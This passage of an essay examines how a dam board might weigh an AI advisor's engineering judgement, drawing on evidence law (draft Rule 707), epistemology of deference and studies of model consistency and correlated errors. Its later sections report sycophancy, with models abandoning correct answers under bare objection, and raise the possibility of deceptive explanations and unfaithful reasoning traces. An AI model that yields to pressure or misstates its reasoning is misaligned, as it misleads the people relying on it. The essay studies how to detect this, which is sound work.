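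Later work suggests that allegiance sways experts only when the evidence leaves some room for interpretation. McAuliff and Arter (2016), in *Adversarial Allegiance*, asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl, some for the prosecution and some for the defence. The side that had hired them made little difference to what they planned to emphasise in their testimony when the interview was highly suggestive, but it mattered when the interview was mostly sound. As in Murrie's experiment, allegiance had more effect where experts had more discretion.

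In *Blind Expertise* (2010), the law professor Christopher Robertson proposed a remedy in which an intermediary chooses the expert, who gives an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. The dam board can easily do the same with an AI advisor. The advisor has no client, but the member who types the question may badly want to avoid the cost of a repair, and the wording may reveal that wish. The board could have someone with no stake in the answer write the question, leaving out what the board hopes to hear and what the certificate concluded. The certificate would still count, but as separate evidence. Blinding the question does not remove biases from the model's training or its developer's interests.

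### AI output with no expert behind it

If an expert uses an AI system to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies to the opinion and therefore to the system. The rule does not clearly apply if nobody calls an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who reports a facial-recognition match but only "pressed the button" and does not know how the program works. A certificate can show that the printout came from the program, but not that the result is right.

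The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The draft it published in August 2025 would have applied the conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

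The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Some critics, including the Justice Department, saw no problem to solve. The department told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without an expert, and that courts could already deal with it if they did. A submission in the hearing packet from U.S. Courts also called such attempts improbable. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that they were already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues were seeing this kind of evidence. She did not object to software that merely copies a phone's contents, but she was concerned about AI that searches the copy for patterns or infers who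 knows whom, as an expert would normally do. The defenders have the stronger point because even a rare case of this kind can send someone to prison, though their examples do not show how common such cases are.

Other critics feared the rule would make matters worse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. The rule might seem to invite AI evidence without an expert by describing how to offer it. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this". Many commenters also complained that "machine-generated" could cover almost anything that comes out of a computer, and some wanted separate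 reliability standards for AI. Daniel Capra, the committee's drafting adviser, resisted separate standards because the same AI result would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

### The May 2026 redraft

In May 2026 the committee considered several redrafts, which replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required parties to give notice before using such evidence. The main disagreement was over when to require a human expert. One version always required an expert to establish that the system was reliable, and another also required the expert to appear at trial. Members preferred a middle version, under which the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the court could rely on other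 proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

The draft note to this version is close to a checklist that a dam board could use. Under it, a court would usually consider whether the training data represent the people or things in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. The court would also ask whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the other side has had enough information to challenge it.

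For systems that nobody can explain, the note recommends a stricter approach, in which courts would usually find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and presenting studies that show few errors. This seems right for the board too. Its members need some reason to trust the advisor, and a low measured error rate on similar gates can provide one even if no engineer can trace how the model reached its answer.

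The committee did not send the redraft out for public comment. It put off the decision to a meeting set for October 15, 2026, in Boston, where it wanted to hear from technologists and practising lawyers. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that represents corporate and defence lawyers, describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes are necessary at all.

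In early December, Rule 707 was still a draft. A revised text needs a parent committee's approval before it can go out for comment again, and that committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to the notices in PRIA's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Even before the autumn meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was at least three years from taking effect. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is drafting its own civil rules on such evidence.

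### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Under the hearsay rule, witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them outside court to prove that it is true. Courts distrust such statements because the original speaker was not under oath and the other side could not question them. But the rule covers only statements by persons. Bellin points out in an abstract, posted by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

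Some such statements would still be admissible, because hearsay law has many exceptions. Bellin considers this framework "surprisingly well-suited" to sorting AI evidence, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thought the hearsay rule probably could not apply. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Bellin's proposal starts sensibly, by requiring a party to have a reason for an AI's statement to be admitted. It would also spare courts from treating every chatbot remark as an expert report. But several of the exceptions rest on assumptions about people, for example that someone who has just had a shock has no time to invent a lie, and a court can learn nothing about a language model from those assumptions. The most promising is the residual exception, under which a court considers whether the circumstances and any corroborating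 evidence make a statement trustworthy. For a technical claim, though, the court would soon be asking about error rates and validation, much as it would under Rule 707.

### An advisor that cannot take the oath

A human expert who lies under oath risks prison, and one who performs badly under questioning may lose future work. Cross-examination can also reveal who is paying the expert, what the expert left out and whether the expert has said something different before. An AI system can answer follow-up questions indefinitely, but it risks nothing by answering falsely. Its explanation of a conclusion is more output from the same system, so if the system is mistaken or deceptive, the explanation could be too. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests warning juries not to assume evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine".

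The other side could still attack the output with studies, opposing experts or earlier answers that contradict it. Some of these methods work better on a machine than on a person. The dam board can have an AI advisor assess the same gate two hundred times in an afternoon, with small changes to the load and no memory of its earlier answers, while no court could make an engineer do that.

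## Why not simply adopt the better-informed advisor's answer?

If an AI advisor is right about steel gates more often than the dam board is, a board that sometimes overrules it will probably make more mistakes than one that never does. This is the main argument for preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons. Its opponents hold the total evidence view, which treats an authority's judgement as one strong reason to weigh alongside the others. Both views apply to technical claims, and the board still makes the decision.

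### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument with the example of an investor deciding whether to sell shares. All the investor knows about a financial expert is that she makes the right choice more often than he does. If he forms his own opinion and gives hers extra weight when they disagree, he will be wrong only as often as she is in the cases where he follows her, but he will keep his own higher error rate in the cases where he doesn't. Raz concluded that the investor can match her record only by letting her judgement replace his completely. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from actions to beliefs.

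Suppose the board faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions about gates, with "yes" and "no" equally likely at the outset. The advisor answers 95% correctly and the board 70%, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 665 questions, only the advisor on 285, only the board on 35, and neither on 15. A board that always follows the advisor gets 950 right. If it follows its own opinion in a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements, it gets about 888 right, and if it does so in half of them, it gets 825.

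Zagzebski argues that conscientious self-governance requires following an authority, even though this may sound like giving up one's independence. People who want the truth and know that someone else finds it more often have a reason of their own to follow that person.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, defends preemption but doubts that Raz's argument supports it. The investor has only two options, because failing to decide has the same result as not selling, but someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement. An expert is more likely to be wrong when a novice disagrees with her, so a novice who suspends judgement in some of those cases can make fewer errors than she does. If the dam board suspended judgement in all 320 disagreements, it would hold 15 false beliefs instead of 50, but it would also give up 285 true ones. That is worthwhile only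 if a false belief does more than about eight times as much harm as a true one does good.

That could easily be true for a dam above a town. But the gate stays in service while the board decides, so the board is in much the same position as the investor. Unless it uses the time to test the gate, suspending judgement amounts to relying on the old certificate.

Keren also denies that being more reliable than the novice is enough. He imagines "ignorant Al", who knows that he will probably get a question wrong and that "sophomore Sue" is only slightly less likely to get it wrong. Following her is the best Al can do, but he isn't justified in believing what she says unless he has grounds for thinking that she has good reasons herself. A government that orders everyone to drive on the left creates a reason to do so, but an advisor can't make a gate unsafe by calling it unsafe. The advisor can only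 pass on whatever support the claim already had. An AI system that beat the board by 60% to 55% would therefore deserve little deference.

### How an expert's view can cancel a layperson's evidence

A second argument for preemption concerns how an expert's judgement affects the evidence a layperson already has. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red. A trustworthy colleague tells him that they are under a red light. She hasn't said that they are another colour, but Fred can no longer judge their colour by how they look. Philosophers call her information an undercutting defeater.

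Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that learning an authority's belief gives a layperson a reason to adopt it, and also a reason to think it comes from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. On their view, the layperson should then stop relying on that evidence directly. Suppose a board thinks its gate is sound because it has held for twenty winters, but its advisor expects the gate to fail. If the advisor knew about those winters, it has already taken them into account, and the board would count them twice by weighing them against the warning.

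This version of preemption requires less deference than it seems to, because the layperson sets aside only reasons that belong to the expert's field. According to *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger's (2022) overview of the debate, Grundmann still allows a layperson to reject an expert's claim because other experts disagree, because it contains a logical mistake, or because it has false implications in another discipline.

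The standard counterexample to preemption is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of the view, objects that it leaves the patient no way to reject even obviously false advice. Grundmann answers that what seems absurd to a layperson is sometimes true. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would leave a gap of 1.9 metres between the rope and the ground all the way round, though most people expect almost none. A very capable AI advisor will presumably give many answers that seem absurd but are true.

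But the track-record argument does not mean anyone has to take the pills. A patient who always says no is more reliable on that question than a doctor who is right 95% of the time, although the same patient's intuitions about ropes and planets have no such record.

### The total evidence view

Lackey, Jäger and Katherine Dormandy have defended versions of the total evidence view. Their simplest objection to just adopting the expert's answer is that experts don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. He calculated carefully and chose to fly at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the instructor didn't know his pupil's reasons,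 and that they were good ones.

Constantin and Grundmann reply that once a layperson can test a claim as well as the expert can, the claim no longer belongs to the expert's field. An astronomer may predict that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but anyone can look up on a clear night and find that it isn't. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then lose her authority even if the comet appeared as predicted. This dispute matters little to a decision-maker, since both sides let people trust their own eyes.

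A second objection applies when the layperson and the expert agree. Dormandy argues that if a layperson already has a good reason for a conclusion, that reason and the expert's agreement together support the conclusion better than the expert's opinion alone. Under preemption, the layperson would stop relying on a good reason just when an expert has confirmed the conclusion. Preemptionists answer that the expert has probably considered that reason already. How much the layperson's reason adds therefore depends on how independent it is of the expert's evidence.

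Lackey's most troubling objection is about people who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists. They may sincerely judge that their leaders are more likely to be right than they are, and if they set aside their own reasons, they have little left to correct the mistake with. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities if authority requires actually knowing more, but he admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong leaders. The dam board has the same problem, because knowing that only reliable systems count as authorities doesn't help it find out whether its own system is reliable.

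Jäger also thinks preemption neglects understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, rather than drop them and copy the answer. Such understanding matters for a board that will oversee the dam for decades, but it matters less when a flood is expected on Friday.

He accepts that preemption can be appropriate when a layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. The dam board fits that description fairly well on stress analysis, provided it has good evidence that the advisor is reliable.

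### A reviewer who sides with the board

The two views usually recommend the same answer. Across the 1,000 questions, when the board and the advisor disagree, the advisor is right 285 times and the board 35 times. The advisor's answer therefore has about an 89% chance of being right, so both views accept it. They differ only in how confident the board should be. Preemption leaves the probability at 95% because it gives the board's opinion no weight. This difference could matter if the board wanted to be 90% sure before draining the reservoir.

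Now suppose the board asks an outside reviewer who is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of everyone else's, and the reviewer sides with the board. The reviewer is nine times as likely to do so if the board is right as if it is wrong, so the odds for the advisor's answer fall from 285 to 35 to 285 to 315, a probability of 47.5%. On the total evidence view, the board's answer now has slightly more support.

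A strict preemptionist would still follow the advisor as the most reliable source. A more flexible one could count the reviewer as a second authority while ignoring the board's own opinion. The advisor's answer would then have a 68% chance of being right, and the board should still accept it. On the total evidence view, the board's own opinion also counts, and although the board is right only 70% of the time, its opinion is enough to make the advisor's answer more likely wrong than right.

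| Situation | Chance the advisor is right, ignoring the board's opinion | Chance the advisor is right, counting it |
|---|---|---|
| The board agrees with the advisor | 95% | 98% |
| The board disagrees | 95% | 89% |
| The board disagrees and the reviewer sides with it | 68% | 47.5% |

The practical gain is small. The board and the reviewer would both disagree with the advisor on about 60 of the 1,000 questions, and siding with them every time would give only three more correct answers than siding with the advisor. The gain also depends on the reviewer's independence from the board. Suppose the reviewer is still right 90% of the time overall but repeats 30% of the board's mistakes, perhaps because both have read the same certificate. The probability that the advisor's answer is correct then rises back to 71%, and someone holding either view would accept it again.

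### More evidence or better reasoning

Whether to adopt an expert's answer also depends on why the expert is better. Philosophers who work with probabilities express complete deference as a rule:

your probability for a claim, on learning that the expert's probability is x = x

If a forecaster you trust in this way gives an 80% chance of rain, your own probability becomes 80%, whatever it was before. Philosophers call such a forecaster's probabilities an expert function for you.

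Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A "database expert" has more information than you do, while an "analyst expert" is better at judging what a piece of information implies. If an expert has all your evidence and reasons at least as well as you do, the rule makes sense. But an expert who only reasons better may be missing something you know. Adam Elga calls such a person a guru, and the rule has to change:

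your probability for a claim, on learning that the guru's probability given your extra evidence is x = x

In other words, you should believe what the guru would believe after hearing what you know.

An AI advisor may have far more engineering knowledge than anyone on a dam's board but less information about that particular dam. Suppose a board member remembers that a contractor welded a cracked gate arm last spring, but the files the board gave the advisor don't mention it. The board shouldn't simply adopt the advisor's answer, but it shouldn't guess at a correction either, because the members don't know whether the weld restored the arm's strength or left new stresses in the steel. They should tell the advisor about the weld and ask again. The new answer will then draw on both their evidence and the advisor's skill, and the case for adopting it will be at least as good as before. Asking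 again might take another appointment with a human expert, but it usually takes minutes with an AI system.

The advisor may change its answer because the user seems unhappy with it rather than because of the new fact. In the tests by Alnasser and colleagues, which used stock objections such as "That's completely false", GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The description of the weld should therefore be as neutral as the original question.

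### Lange's default and its four exceptions

Lange sees why preemption appeals in the case of AI, since some specialised systems are very accurate and never get tired. But he thinks the usual objections become stronger. A system with an impressive record can look infallible, so users may assume that its answer already takes into account whatever they know. And if a doctor adopts an AI diagnosis without learning which features the system relied on, she sets aside her own medical reasoning and has no other reasoning to replace it.

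Under Lange's alternative, a user defers to an AI authority by default, but withholds or reconsiders that deference if any of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

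Lange calls this a total evidence view, but it works more like preemption with exceptions. Unless one of the conditions holds, the user defers, and the rule does not call for a board that disagrees to lower its confidence from 95% to 89%. The first three conditions concern whether the source deserves authority on this question, and a preemptionist like Grundmann could accept all of them. Only the fourth brings in the user's own reasons about the claim. One of Lange's two suggestions for that case is to prompt the system for an updated assessment, which is how one would treat a guru. The other is to weigh one's own reasoning against the system's conclusion, and this is his only clear departure from preemption.

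Lange's rule may still lead to different habits. People who have to watch for exceptions need to stay competent enough to notice them, and he hopes this will keep doctors, lawyers and engineers from losing their skills. That seems optimistic if exceptions are rare, because a doctor who defers in 99 cases out of 100 gets little practice at using her own judgment.

Lange also limits the default to systems with sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect when an exception applies. He thought in 2025 that few AI systems met this standard, though some specialised tools for reading medical images came close. A board that consults a general chatbot about spillway gates would first have to establish that the default applies.

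### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

Rico Hauswald argues that an AI system can be an epistemic authority, at least in a functional sense. As Alnasser and colleagues summarise his 2025 article, people know less than the system, can't see how it reaches its answers and defer to it, much as they do with human authorities. Zagzebski's definition also allows this. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, an authority is whatever a conscientious person would let stand in for her in trying to get the truth, including an object or even a strategy.

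In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* also opposes the idea that high accuracy could oblige people to rely on an AI system's predictions.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with instruments such as clocks and calculators, which people trust because of their design and calibration. The owner of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish soon learns how far to trust the prediction by seeing when the machine actually finishes. Lack and colleagues worry that people treat a chatbot's fluent text as authoritative without a similar check.

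The track-record argument depends only on reliability, which a smoke alarm can have, but other arguments for deference depend on trust between people. Keren points out that parents who trust a babysitter don't install cameras throughout the house, and he thinks that trusting a speaker similarly means not weighing all the other evidence as a precaution. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that trusting someone can mean taking fewer precautions without giving them all up.

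If Mizrahi is right about responsibility, it is hard to see how the argument from trust could extend to AI. A board that secretly checked everything its chief engineer told it would be treating her badly, but it would not wrong an AI advisor by checking its work. The board therefore has a good reason to follow a reliable AI system's answers, but no reason not to test them.

### Recognising an exception

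In theory, nobody should expect to do worse by following the total evidence view than by following preemption. Someone who gave every reason exactly the weight it deserved would follow the advisor whenever that was best. Preemption is attractive because real people don't weigh reasons that well. Both sides accept that experts are sometimes wrong and that a layperson sometimes knows something the experts don't. They disagree about whether laypeople can recognize those cases.

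The 320 disagreements show how hard this is. Suppose the board overrules the advisor whenever it thinks it has a special reason, and that it does so in 60% of the 35 cases where the board is right and 10% of the 285 cases where the advisor is right. The board gains 21 correct answers and loses about 28, so it does worse than if it always deferred. It is six times as likely to overrule the advisor when the board is right as when it is wrong, which most people would call good judgement, but it would have to be more than eight times as likely to gain anything. If the advisor were right 99% of the time, that figure would rise to more than 42.

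A board's sense that it has found an exception therefore becomes less useful as AI advisors improve, even if the board's judgement stays the same. Experiments can test how well people choose when to override AI advice.

Some exceptions are much easier to verify than others. A validation report may show which types of gate the developers tested, an outside engineer can say whether they disagree, and anyone can search the advisor's files for the weld. But the board can't verify a member's feeling that the answer must be wrong, and the rope around the equator shows how misleading such a feeling can be. The board could agree in advance which exceptions it will accept, and require any member who claims one to show the others the evidence. A member with only a hunch could still ask the advisor a question or request a test of the gate, but could not dismiss the warning.

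## What does consistency show?

Consistency is the cheapest of the four factors to test, because the dam board needs neither an engineer nor a record of old floods. It only has to ask the advisor more questions and compare the answers. There are four ways to do this:

- Reword the question. "Will the gate fail in the certified flood?" should get the same answer as "Would a flood of the certified size break this gate?"
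- Repeat the question word for word in separate sessions, since a language model's answers usually vary somewhat at random.
- Ask related questions whose answers have to fit together. The chance that the gate fails and the chance that it holds must add up to 100%.
- Object to the answer without giving a reason, and see whether the advisor changes it.

Answers are easy to compare when each is a number or a yes or no. For longer answers, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses a second model to sort all the responses into groups whose members are compatible with one another.

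### Checks without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes these checks for models that know more than the people checking them. In 2023 nobody could say how likely Argentina was to win the 2026 World Cup. But a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning could not sensibly give it less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model did, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, though the check could not show which.

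"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" starts with chess, where programs already play far better than people. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Across 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at zero once Black had played it. A beginner can see that something is wrong there without knowing the right move.

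Language models did much worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in 11% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 points. Its forecasts also broke Bayes' rule by a wide margin in 59% of cases. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the older GPT-3.5 denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

Current models are more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability. Suppose the advisor puts the chance that the gate's arm is cracked at 20%, the chance of failure with a cracked arm at 70%, and the chance of failure with a sound arm at 5%. These numbers imply an 18% chance of failure (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05). If the advisor says 40% when the board asks directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

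Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the implied one by less than two percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps, and Potash reworded some questions to find out why. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Part of Gemini's gap stayed the same in every wording, so asking again would not remove that part.

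In all seven models, answers with a large gap between the direct and implied figures were also further from the truth. This is partly arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be nearly right, but the board can still use a large gap as a warning sign without knowing the correct answer. The board can't tell from the gap which number to keep. When Gemini's two figures conflicted, the implied one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error.

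Forcing the numbers to agree also does little to make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) moved a GPT-5.1 system's forecasts to the nearest consistent set. This removed every contradiction but cut the forecasts' error score by only 2.8%. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind related forecasts cut it by 9.3%. The board would do better to look for the mistake behind a contradiction, perhaps by having someone check the arm, than to adjust the numbers until they agree.

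### Steady mistakes

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong because an advisor can make the same mistake every time. Whether testers find a contradiction also depends on how hard they look. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions likely to cause failures, instead of choosing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many failures.

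Wrong answers are often consistent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models from two leading families on varied versions of financial questions. Of the wrong answers, 60% were at least 80% consistent across the versions, and most of those were identical in every version. Even if every correct answer had been that consistent, this level of consistency would have been only 1.7 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones.

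Suppose the dam board's advisor is also steady on 60% of its wrong answers, and on 95% of its correct ones (an invented figure). If its "unsafe" verdict is steady, the board's estimate rises from 67% to 76%. If the verdict wavers, the estimate drops to 20%, and that possibility is the main reason to run the test.

When a more capable advisor is wrong, it may be more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the models made fewer mistakes, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of hard science questions, the larger model's wrong answers matched 74% of the time with reasoning and 61% without.

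Althoubi also describes work by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Shuffling the answer options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the order of the options. The figures are rough because they come from students' separate runs, but they suggest the board will learn more from rewording a question than from repeating it.

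It is less clear whether a board choosing between two advisors should prefer the more consistent one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that forecasting systems that more closely followed certain rules of conditional probability were also more accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found nearly the opposite in medicine. They had ten models produce something, such as an example of a concept, then judge whether it qualified. The more self-consistent models repeated more mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic.

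These results may not conflict. A model that readily approves its own work will look consistent on the second test, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. Coherent probabilities therefore seem the better reason to prefer an advisor.

### When five advisors count as one

Agreement among several AI systems, or several runs of one system, is worth less than it looks if they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, r, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when every source errs on exactly the same questions. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors correlate at r, the variance only falls to (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n of its original size. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent sources gives:

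effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.95 count as about 1.04 independent sources, and five with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.3. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.7, that limit is about 1.43.

Correlations this high do occur. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested juries made by running one model several times and taking a majority vote on which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 in juries of Qwen3 models and at 0.664 to 0.706 in juries of models from the developer MiniMax. Predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by about 8 percentage points when they treated the votes as independent, and by less than 1 when they allowed for the correlation. Juries that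 mixed model families also did worse than independent voters would have.

Better models from rival companies also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about nine times in ten at a similar task but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their unanimous verdicts matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from equally accurate but independent voters would have matched it almost always.

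| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs of a Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| Five runs of a MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Six leading and five weaker open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

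The last panel has the most independent errors, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok, because its weaker members were often wrong. The effective number measures how much independent information a panel contains, but it doesn't predict how accurate the panel's vote will be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

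Goldman's ratio for a second expert gives the board a more direct measure of how much another source's agreement adds. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that grades work against a list of criteria. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. Even if the language models always agreed with Jev when it was right, agreement from one of them on such a confident verdict would multiply the odds that Jev was right by only 1.04.

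None of these studies involved steel gates, and the correlation could be lower for them. A board with old cases could measure the correlation. A board without them should treat agreement among several AI systems as little more evidence than one system's answer, and look for a source likely to make different mistakes, such as an engineer who inspects the gate.

### When the user objects

Language models are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Alnasser and colleagues cite an experiment by Laban and colleagues (2024) in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

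A taxonomy from September 2026 distinguishes six kinds of objection. A user can dispute the fact, the evidence, the fit with established knowledge, or the model's competence, right to advise or responsibility for possible harm. Across all the replies, models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened it 18% and dropped it 15%. They rarely replaced it with a different claim. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that gave way on a fact was usually retreating from a correct answer.

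The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the answer has changed. Models apologised in a third of replies, and in 59% of those they kept their original claim. A board member who reads "you're absolutely right, I apologise" still has to compare the new answer with the old one.

The kind of objection also mattered. Questioning the evidence for a model's advice made the model keep its claim 9.4 percentage points more often than usual for advice, while telling it that it wasn't qualified to advise made it keep its claim 6.7 points less often. Neither objection is evidence of whether the advice is correct. More capable models were not reliably firmer. When users said the advice could cause real harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 points less often than usual, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often. The board should therefore test its own advisor with the objections its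 members are likely to make.

### Changing an answer for a reason

An advisor that never changed its answer would pass every test of this kind, but it would be useless to a board that had just remembered a relevant fact, such as a weld on the gate arm. The objections in the taxonomy included no new evidence, so they show how models respond to pressure, not how well they respond to facts.

The board can test both. In one session it objects without giving a reason, in a second it mentions the weld, and in a third it mentions the gate's new coat of paint. Only the weld should change the answer much. The board can also start a new session and mention the weld in the first question. If the advisor is responding to the evidence, it should reach about the same answer whether it learns of the weld at the start or after it has already answered.

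Courts treat a change of mind similarly. Under *Skidmore*, inconsistency counts against an agency's opinion, but an agency may still change its policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the US broadcasting regulator had begun to penalise isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain more if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones.

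That last requirement fits the dam board best, since its question is entirely factual. The board should look for a reason it can confirm, such as the contractor's invoice for the weld. If only an annoyed message came between the two answers, the second adds no information about the gate, and the board should go back to the first answer but trust it a little less.

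## What does the advisor's stated reasoning show?

Even a steady answer can be wrong, so the dam board will also want to know why the advisor expects the gate to fail. The advisor may offer an argument, which anyone with the right knowledge can assess. The board may also be able to read the trace, or chain of thought, the text a model generates step by step before it answers. If a member asks the advisor why it gave that answer, it will write a new explanation.

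An argument makes an answer more credible, whoever wrote it, if its premises are true, its steps are valid and somebody can check both. Suppose the advisor states that the water pushes on the gate with a force equal to the weight of 180 tonnes. For a flat, upright gate, the force in tonnes is half the width times the square of the water's depth, both in metres. If the gate is 10 metres wide and the water is 6 metres deep, the force is half of 10 times 36, which any member can confirm is 180. But the members can't check the next step, which is working out how much load the gate's steel arms can take before buckling.

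A reasoning trace could help even where the board can't follow the argument, just as watching an engineer measure every weld gives a client some reason to trust her. But the trace would have to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and it would have to show a method that leads to right answers more often than wrong ones.

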